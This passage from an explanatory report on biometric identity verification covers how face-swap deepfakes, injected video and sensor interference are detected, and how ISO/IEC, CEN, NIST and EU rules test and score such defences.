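An existing deepfake detector, not trained on either program, scored every frame. The researchers report how well the scores separated attacks from genuine sessions as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

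The detector's AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 when averaged over their actions. The first five actions alone gave 0.987, so longer sequences added almost nothing. The detector was the same throughout, which suggests that movement exposed flaws that were less visible in a still face.

Not every action helped. One program used a model trained on a particular face, while the other worked from a few reference photographs and had a feature to keep hands and other objects visible in front of the swapped face. The table shows the AUC for each.

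| What the user did | Program with a trained model | Program using reference photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Most of these differences are too uncertain to support a ranking. The clearest is the fall from 0.910 to 0.840 when users covered part of their face. This is awkward for NIST's advice that services with live agents use unpredictable requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face. ISO/IEC recommends something similar to provoke errors. Firc and colleagues' result suggests that the makers of at least one program have dealt with partly covered faces. But the researchers did not repeat the test with that feature turned off, so they cannot be sure it caused the fall. A human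 agent might also notice errors that this detector missed.

The complete system, which also required users to finish every action in time, missed 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. With so few sessions, from six people of one broad ethnic group, the true error rates could easily be twice as high. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept. It is decent evidence that active challenges help detect face swaps, but not that a bank would achieve the same low miss rate.

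### Timing the response

A face swap takes time to compute, so the delay before a correct response is another clue. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, recommends random challenges with strict time limits for this reason. Firc and colleagues measured a median delay of 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 seconds with the trained-model program and 3.6 seconds with the other program. Attack sessions were slower for all six volunteers.

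The difference is too small to rely on alone. The AUC for average delay was 0.732, so a genuine user was slower than an attacker in roughly a quarter of random pairs. A strict time limit would reject people who are old, tired or unsure what the app wants them to do. The gap may also shrink as computers get faster. Timing was most informative when users covered their face, with an AUC of 0.800, so it partly made up for the detector's weakness in that case.

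Xu and colleagues add that the server must do the timing. A network attacker can interfere with the messages that computers use to set their clocks, and some versions of Android have recorded times that were wrong by several seconds. Errors of that size would hide the difference in timing between a genuine user and a face swap.

### Challenging the camera instead of the person

In a passive challenge, the service sends an instruction that the user cannot control and may not notice. ISO/IEC's example is a command that makes the camera change focus in a certain pattern, which should then appear in the video. An app can also compare the video with readings from the phone's accelerometer. If the background sways while the phone is lying still, the video probably came from somewhere other than the phone's camera.

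Xu and colleagues favour what they call a proactive approach, in which the device shines a random pattern of light on the user and the server checks the reflection. If the screen shows six flashes, each in one of four colours that the server picks at random, there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences, so a prepared video has about a 0.02% chance of containing the right one. The pattern also helps against presentation attacks, because light reflects differently from a flat screen than from a nose and cheeks.

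This is one of the few defences that test the scene and the source together. The reflection shows that something face-shaped was there and that the camera was filming it during the session. But an attacker who knows which colours the screen is showing could try to add matching light to a fake, and if the attacker is using a live face swap, the real flashes light their own face too. Xu and colleagues argue that simulating the reflection would take a lot of resources. They may be right, but they tested models that examine single images, not systems of this kind.

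*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes asking the user to follow a moving point with their eyes while changes in brightness make their pupils widen or shrink. A fake would have to reproduce the voluntary gaze and the involuntary pupil response at once. The evidence so far is a computer simulation based on published reaction times, in which repeated rounds improved the detection of deepfakes only where the fake took extra time to produce. Kably says the method needs tests on people before anyone makes claims about its use.

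### Protecting the sensor from stray signals

None of these checks deals reliably with a laser that makes a microphone register speech, because the false reading comes from the genuine microphone. A defence against this attack has to begin at the sensor.

Filtering removes frequencies that the sensor does not need to measure. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues found that a filter cut an injected radio signal in a wireless headset by 40 decibels, to a ten-thousandth of its power, while letting the sound through. A filter against ultrasonic commands has to come before the component that turns them into audible speech.

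Shielding keeps the signal out. Foo Kune and colleagues measured a 40-decibel reduction even with a shield that had large gaps. To overcome that loss in open space, an attacker would need about 10,000 times the power or would have to be 100 times closer. However, a shield must leave an opening for whatever the sensor is meant to measure.

Randomised probing applies challenge-response to sensors. PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues proposed in 2015, works with active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The system briefly stops sending at random moments. The sensor should then receive nothing, so if it still reports a signal, someone else is transmitting. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to notice the silence and stop at once, which physical and computing delays make impossible, at least in principle.

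The method works only if the sensor takes its measurement before the attacker can react. If the attacker needs a millionth of a second, the sensor must take readings at least a million times a second. Shin and colleagues objected that this would demand too much computing in practice. The method also does not cover passive sensors, such as microphones and thermometers, which send out no signal.

Zhang and Rasmussen extended the idea to passive sensors in 2020 by switching the sensor itself on and off in a secret random pattern. While it is off, the reading should be close to zero, so radio waves that enter through the wiring stand out. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to guess the pattern. If *n* secret bits determine it, the chance of guessing correctly is

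1 / 2^*n*

which is about one in a thousand for ten bits and one in a million for twenty. The method should do less against ultrasound or light that acts on the sensing element, because switching off the element would silence the false signal along with the true one.

### Comparing sensors

A system can also compare several sensors and look for one that disagrees. Xiao and colleagues say this works because attacking many sensors at once is hard. For example, different models of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect another. Of the 15 kinds of defence they compare, extra sensors are the only one they rate as high in cost, maintenance and effect on usability. For accelerometers, they suggest a cheaper version that puts several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies inside one device.

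The comparison can fail if one sensor dominates. A common way to combine measurements is to weight each by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is its typical error. Suppose a car's satellite receiver is usually accurate to 1 metre and its LiDAR, on a featureless road, to 10 metres. The weights are 1 and 0.01, so the satellite reading counts for 99% of the result. An attacker who shifts that reading by 5 metres moves the car's estimate of its position by 4.95 metres. Xiao and colleagues describe a demonstration in autonomous driving in which an attacker who falsified only the satellite signal could take control of the combined estimate when the LiDAR and motion-sensor readings were both uncertain.

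A comparison also fails if the attacker changes every reading consistently, as in the false data injection that Liu, Ning and Reiter described for electricity grids. In the simplest case, three meters measure the same quantity and each reads 10. The operator takes the average as the best estimate and checks how far the readings are from it. The mismatch in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

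| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to one meter | 12, 10, 10 | 10.67 | 1.63 |
| Adds 2 to two meters | 12, 12, 10 | 11.33 | 1.63 |
| Adds 2 to all three | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 |

Adding 2 to one meter's reading leaves a visible mismatch. Adding 2 to all three moves the estimate further from the truth without creating a mismatch. If two meters are false, the mismatch still triggers the alarm, but a majority vote would discard the only unaltered reading.

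In a real grid, where the meters measure different quantities, the attacker has to alter every reading that the false state of the grid would have affected. This suggests that the operator can defend the grid without protecting every meter. If nobody can change the reading of just one of the three meters in the example, the attacker can no longer move the estimate without leaving a mismatch, and the operator knows which meter to trust.

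Signatures would protect a meter against someone on the network who rewrites its readings. They would not help if the attacker sent interference through a power supply that all three meters shared. Each meter would then sign a reading of 12, so every signature would be valid and the readings would agree. Xiao and colleagues give this as a case where extra sensors are useless, because the interference can reach them all. A meter on a separate supply would be more likely to still read 10.

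## How resistance is tested and what rules demand

A bank that buys a defence against masks or injected video usually has to rely on a laboratory's tests. The laboratory tests presentation attack detection (PAD) by showing the product many artefacts and genuine users and counting its mistakes. It tests injection attack detection (IAD) by trying to get false samples into the system and, if it succeeds, scoring the effort required.

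Whether a mask gets through can depend on the light, the angle and the wearer, so a tester has to repeat the attack many times to learn how often it works. An injection depends more on a flaw in software, which will usually still be there at the next attempt. ISO/IEC's draft standard on injection attacks therefore calls for little repetition. Under the draft, a laboratory has discovered a vulnerability once an attack gets through, and has exploited it once it reproduces the attack at least once more.

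### Error rates for presentation attacks

Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines the error rates for PAD. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of attacks that PAD lets through. Laboratories calculate it separately for each species of instrument, such as silicone masks made from one recipe:

APCER = (attacks of one species that PAD classifies as bona fide) / (all attacks of that species)

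The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, covers the opposite mistake, which inconveniences genuine users:

BPCER = (bona fide presentations that PAD classifies as attacks) / (all bona fide presentations)

A product that accepted everything would have a BPCER of 0% and an APCER of 100%, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Both rates describe PAD alone, but an impostor also has to match the victim. For a complete verification system, ISO/IEC uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR:

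IAPAR = (impostor attacks of one species that the whole system accepts) / (all impostor attacks of that species)

Suppose a laboratory presents masks of enrolled people 100 times. PAD passes 20 of the presentations, and 15 of those 20 match the victim, so the APCER is 20% and the IAPAR is 15%. If the masks had been poor likenesses and only one of the 20 had matched, the IAPAR would have been 1% with the same PAD. A low IAPAR can therefore result from good PAD or from bad masks, so a bank that plans to combine the PAD with another company's face recognition needs the APCER.

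A system can also achieve a low IAPAR by rejecting nearly everyone. To account for this, ISO/IEC added the relative IAPAR in the 2023 edition. It is the sum of the IAPAR and the share of genuine users whom the system rejects at the same threshold. A system with an IAPAR of 3% that rejects 4% of genuine users has a relative IAPAR of 7%. A system that rejects everyone has a relative IAPAR of 100%, even though its IAPAR is 0%.

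### Why the worst species matters more than the average

ISO/IEC gives the example of two systems that a laboratory attacks with ten species of instrument.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected overall | 90% | 85% |
| Detection of nine of the species | 100% | 85% |
| Detection of the tenth species | 0% | 85% |
| Highest APCER | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average. But an attacker who discovers its weakness can succeed every time by using the tenth species, so ISO/IEC considers System 1 the worse system in a security analysis. The ranking reverses if something else keeps attackers from using the tenth species. A guard beside the camera, for example, might notice a bulky mask that the software misses.

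System 2 is hardly secure either. If it allows five attempts and they are independent, an attacker with any of the ten species gets through with probability

1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56%

Real products have similarly uneven results. In 2023 NIST published a test of 82 PAD algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of attack. Some algorithms caught two or three types well, but none caught all nine.

A perfect score also doesn't prove that PAD stops every attack. If it stops all 100 presentations of one species, the true APCER could still be up to about 3% at 95% confidence, and this limit holds only if the presentations were independent. A laboratory that showed the same mask 100 times would learn much more about that mask than about the species. ISO/IEC adds that another tester could get a higher or lower rate with the same species, because skill and practice matter, and that error rates from different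 laboratories may not be comparable.

Testers cannot easily use one large library of attack recordings to test every product. PAD often uses extra sensors, such as a depth camera, so recordings from one device may be useless for testing another. Even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements worthless, according to ISO/IEC. A bank should therefore check that the laboratory tested the version it is buying.

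The BPCER also varies with test conditions. In Howard and colleagues' tests of commercial PAD systems, automatic picture-taking and low light both increased errors, and only one system kept its BPCER below 3% throughout. A laboratory that tests volunteers only in good light may therefore report a lower BPCER than customers experience in dim rooms.

### Scoring the effort behind an injection

ISO/IEC's draft on injection attacks defines no error rate for attacks at all. The laboratory measures the BPCER on genuine users, or the false non-match rate (FNMR) if it is testing a complete system, and gives points to each attack that succeeds. (The formula for FNMR in the draft is a copy of the one for BPCER, so it counts users whom the system flags as attackers and not those whose faces fail to match. This is presumably a slip.)

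The scoring method comes from security evaluations of smartcards. The laboratory scores each successful attack on seven criteria, once for discovery and once for exploitation. Discovery covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, while exploitation covers the effort of repeating it under real conditions with the knowledge and tools from discovery.

| Criterion | Discovery | Exploitation | What earns the most points |
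|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–10 | 0–10 | More than 25 working days |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 | Experts from several unrelated fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0–6 | 0–5 | The developer's most closely guarded information |
| Equipment | 0–6 | 0–10 | Several kinds of very expensive or restricted equipment |
| Access to the product | 0–4 | 0–4 | For example, a copy with critical protections switched off |
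| Access to the victim's biometrics | 0–8 | 0–8 | A sample that requires the victim's full cooperation |
| Scrutiny | 0–2 | 0–3 | A trained operator watching remotely |

More points mean a harder attack. A photograph of the victim's face scores zero because attackers can find one on social media, while an iris image that requires special equipment and the victim's cooperation scores eight in each phase. A laboratory may ask the developer to switch off a protection to save time, but this adds points because a real attacker would not get the same help.

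ISO/IEC rates an attack by its total points, with 10 to 19 rated Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate/Substantial, and 40 or more High. The lowest band, 0 to 9, is misleadingly named "No rating" and contains the easiest attacks. If the laboratory marks any criterion as "not practical", it leaves the attack off the scale, on the view that only an organisation such as an intelligence agency could carry it out.

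PAD evaluations can also take effort into account. ISO/IEC has a version of the APCER that gives the error rate for the most successful species within reach of an attacker with given skills and resources. It describes rating attacks by effort as normal practice under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. The injection draft has only effort ratings, while a PAD test also has error rates.

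### A worked score

Suppose a proficient tester, who knows how products of this type normally behave but is not a specialist, needs six days to get a false video into a bank's app. Repeating the attack then takes an afternoon. The tester uses public information, ordinary equipment and an easily available photograph, and nobody watches the attempt.

Discovery takes under seven days (3 points) and requires proficiency (2 points). Exploitation takes under a day (3 points) and also requires proficiency (2 points). All other factors score zero, so the total is 10 and the attack is rated Basic. The table shows how the total changes if the attack needs an expert or has to get past an operator who oversees the session remotely.

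| Attack | Discovery | Exploitation | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient attacker, nobody watching | 3 + 2 | 3 + 2 | 10 | Basic |
| Expert attacker, nobody watching | 3 + 5 | 3 + 4 | 15 | Basic |
| Proficient attacker, operator watching | 3 + 2 + 2 | 3 + 2 + 3 | 15 | Basic |
| Expert attacker, operator watching | 3 + 5 + 2 | 3 + 4 + 3 | 20 | Enhanced Basic |

Automation, by contrast, lowers the score. If the tester writes a program that repeats the attack in under an hour, exploitation time scores 0 instead of 3, and the total in the first row falls to 7. The lower score makes sense because an attack that anyone can repeat quickly is more dangerous.

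The points are judgements, though, and some are questionable. ISO/IEC allows a laboratory to mark an attack as "not practical" when supervision is so thorough that an attacker would lose confidence. Its example is an operator who asks the applicant to move a hand in front of the face. Firc and colleagues found that covering the face made one live face-swapping program harder to detect. A laboratory that excluded an attack because of such a request could therefore leave out one that works.

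### What a system must do to pass

The draft has three levels of evaluation.

| | Basic | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection methods tried | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Species of instrument tried | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Time | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
| Attacks the system must withstand | Up to 19 points | Up to 39 points | Also those with 40 or more |

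The Basic level does not require injection testing. The developer can issue its own statement that the product meets a set of minimum requirements, so "Basic" on a certificate does not necessarily mean that a laboratory attacked the product.

At the upper levels, a system fails if the laboratory finds and reproduces an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation. A system can therefore pass at Substantial even if an attack rated High has succeeded against it. ISO/IEC calls such an attack a residual risk.

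A single point can decide the result, and the points depend partly on how good the laboratory is. Suppose an attack scores 37, including 3 points for the six days the laboratory took to discover it. If discovery had taken eight days, that part of the score would have been 6 and the total 40. The flaw would then have counted as a residual risk, and the product would have passed.

To protect genuine users, the laboratory must carry out at least 300 legitimate transactions and confirm that the rejection rate matches the developer's claim. ISO/IEC recommends, but does not require, a maximum of 15%, or 45 rejections in 300. This limit is generous enough that Verigram's virtual-camera detector, which rejected 14.6% of genuine users at its most lenient setting, would have narrowly met it.

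The draft is inconsistent about the number of attacks. The table of levels requires 10 or 15 species of instrument, but elsewhere the text calls for at least 10 attack types at both upper levels. A laboratory could reach 10 types by testing five species with two methods each, which would satisfy the text but not the table.

### The same attack under CEN's specification

Until ISO/IEC finishes its standard, laboratories test against CEN/TS 18099, the European specification it grew from. Both rate attacks on the same seven criteria, but CEN's numbers have changed from version to version. One CEN working draft required ten attack types and two methods at both the Substantial and High levels. It also started the Basic band at 11 points, so the worked example, which scored 10, would have received "No rating" under that draft but counted as a Basic attack under the ISO/IEC draft.

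The best available evidence for the limits in current use is an interview in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post about a testing laboratory. David Yambay, the laboratory's standards expert, believed that level 2 (Substantial) covers attacks with a weight of 39 and below and level 3 (High) those of 49 and below. The limit of 39 matches the ISO/IEC draft, but the draft sets no upper limit on High attacks other than "not practical". If Yambay remembered correctly, a successful attack with a weight of 52 would be a residual risk under CEN's specification and a failure under ISO/IEC's.

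A bank comparing two certificates should therefore ask which document and version the laboratory used. It should also ask for the scores of any attacks that succeeded, since a product can pass with a known weakness. It may not get an answer, because ISO/IEC lets the developer decide whether to publish the report.

### What a pass leaves untested

A pass means that one laboratory did not find a sufficiently easy attack in the time available. Carta says in his slides that no system is invulnerable. At the Substantial level, the 25 person-days must cover describing the product and the threats to it, making the attack instruments, testing and reporting, while criminals have no deadline and can share what they find.

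Test results and certificates also go out of date because, as ISO/IEC notes, an attack's rating can change. Yambay considers changeable ratings an advantage, since a standard based on effort need not list specific tools. But an attack that needed an expert and several weeks last year may need only a cheap program this year, and a product that passed because the attack scored 42 would fail if the score fell to 35. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026), Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories argues for regular retesting for this reason. Allgrove's company sells such tests, but the argument follows from the scoring method.

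A more serious objection is that a product can pass without anyone learning whether it would recognise a deepfake. ISO/IEC has the laboratory establish a working injection method before it tries different false samples. If the laboratory cannot do so in the time allowed, it does not have to make any false samples.

iProov (2026) announced that its face-verification product had met CEN's High level and a stricter level set by the testing laboratory, Ingenium. According to the company, Ingenium could not establish a successful injection method in 40 days of evaluation. That is a strong result for the product's protection of the data path, since the ISO/IEC draft requires only 30 days at High. But iProov gives no separate result for detecting deepfakes, and without an injection method the laboratory had no ordinary way to get a deepfake into the system.

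Yambay takes roughly the view that a deepfake is harmless if it never arrives, and says his laboratory is not much concerned about which part of a system stops an attack. That is reasonable for judging whether a product is secure today, but less so for a bank that will use the product for several years. If someone finds a new injection method, the only remaining protection will be the part that nobody tested. A laboratory could test that part by asking the developer to switch off the protections of the data path, and the scoring already allows for such help.

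iProov also reports a BPCER of 1.3%. If Ingenium carried out only the 300 transactions that ISO/IEC's draft requires, that would be four rejections, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.4% and 3.4%. Even the upper figure is far below the recommended limit.

The scope of the documents leaves two further gaps. The ISO/IEC document excludes the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so an injection test does not examine the internals of device attestation, one of the better defences against injection. It also excludes presentation attacks, and it strongly recommends but does not require a separate PAD test for complete systems. A product could therefore pass at the High level without a laboratory testing it against masks or other presentation attacks.

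### American requirements

Section 3.14 of SP 800-63A-4, the identity proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, requires providers of remote proofing to detect virtual cameras. It recommends but does not require that they authenticate the sensor, which would be stronger evidence of where a video came from.

NIST probably had little choice, because a provider cannot pick its applicants' webcams and few webcams can prove their identity cryptographically. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation by the camera's built-in software technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because so many consumer cameras are unprotected.

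As a result, the compulsory measure is the one that fraudsters who control their own devices are most likely to evade. It may also miss programs that replace a real camera's pictures.

SP 800-63B-4, the volume on logging in, allows a biometric only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that the customer has registered. A fraudster who can inject a perfect video of the customer's face would still need the phone. Someone opening an account has not registered an authenticator yet, so the identity-proofing rules have to provide more of the protection.

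A private bank can choose whether to follow either volume.

### European requirements

European rules go further by specifying, indirectly, the test that a product must pass. The European Commission's regulations refer to a specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and that specification refers to one from CEN.

The middle document is ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), also known as TS 119 461. It defines two levels of identity proofing, Baseline and the more demanding Extended. The central requirement, quoted in an announcement by the vendor Keyless in FF News, is that an accredited laboratory must test injection attack detection for the Extended level against CEN's specification at level High before the end of 2026. For PAD, ETSI refers to another ISO/IEC standard, 19989-3, which covers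 security evaluation.

The European Commission has made the ETSI specification binding for two groups. The first regulation to apply concerns the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app in which citizens can keep officially issued identity data. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798*, in force since April 2026, applies the Extended level to people who set up a wallet remotely with an electronic identity of only "substantial" assurance. They need additional identity proofing to reach the "high" assurance that a wallet requires.

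The Commission tells member states to rely on a citizen's existing high-assurance electronic identity, where there is one, without repeating the identity proofing. High-level injection certification matters for people who enrol in a wallet remotely with a weaker identity. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* is too broad in concluding that wallets will need this certification to enrol people.

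The regulation contains other safeguards that bear on injection:

- The provider must read the reference portrait from the chip in the identity document and authenticate the chip. An attacker who invents a face can no longer supply both sides of the comparison, because he cannot produce the issuing state's signature on a forged portrait. He could still use a stolen document with a deepfake of its owner.
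- Nobody can use this route if their existing electronic identity was itself issued on the strength of an automated face comparison. Otherwise, a fraudster who had fooled one such check could build on that success with another.
- If the process fails, the provider must give the applicant an explanation and a remedy. This matters for genuine users whom an injection detector rejects.

The Commission does not set a maximum rate for wrongly rejecting users or wrongly accepting impostors. For fully automated checks, providers have to set their own targets based on a risk analysis.

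The other group is qualified trust service providers, companies that issue legally recognised certificates for purposes such as electronic signatures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (European Commission, 2025) applies the ETSI specification to their identity checks from 19 August 2027. By then, an accredited laboratory or national authority, where one has been designated, must also have tested their checks on physical identity documents, and must repeat the test every two years.

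That last requirement may be hard to meet consistently. In July 2025, ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, examined the state of testing in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*. They found no standard for testing how well a system detects forged or injected documents, and called for one comparable to the biometric standards. They wrote that even biometric test specifications were neither widely available nor harmonised across Europe, and that the wording of some requirements left auditors room for interpretation.

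The agencies want every video-based system to combine PAD, injection detection, random challenges and checks for tampering in the video stream. They also prefer reading a document's chip to reading its printed text with a camera. According to Carta, ANSSI created the first certification scheme for remote identity proofing in 2021, and the scheme requires penetration tests with presentation attacks, injection attacks and forged documents. The scheme covers the document as well as the face, unlike CEN's specification and ISO/IEC's draft.

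Neither Commission regulation covers a bank that is only opening an account for a customer. The bank may still benefit, because vendors must have their products tested to sell to wallet providers and can offer the same products to banks.

### Industry certification and the unfinished international standard

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric products. Allgrove reports that the alliance has added injection detection to the requirements of its Biometric Component Certification. An older certificate may cover only matching and presentation attacks, so its date and scope matter to buyers. Allgrove also says that Britain is preparing guidance on injection tests for its digital identity framework.

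ISO/IEC 25456, the international standard on injection attacks, is unfinished. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as a working draft whose comment period had closed, and iBeta expected publication in 2027. Earlier in the year, Allgrove thought it would take almost another two years to mature. The experts at the European Association for Biometrics expect the standard to keep the weighted scoring. They are also discussing a minimum list of injection methods, which would make it harder for a laboratory to reach the required number with easy variations.

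ETSI's specification is changing too. Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461* notes that a full European standard based on the specification was still a draft in July 2026. European law now requires a test based on CEN's specification, which is also provisional because its first term ends in October 2027.
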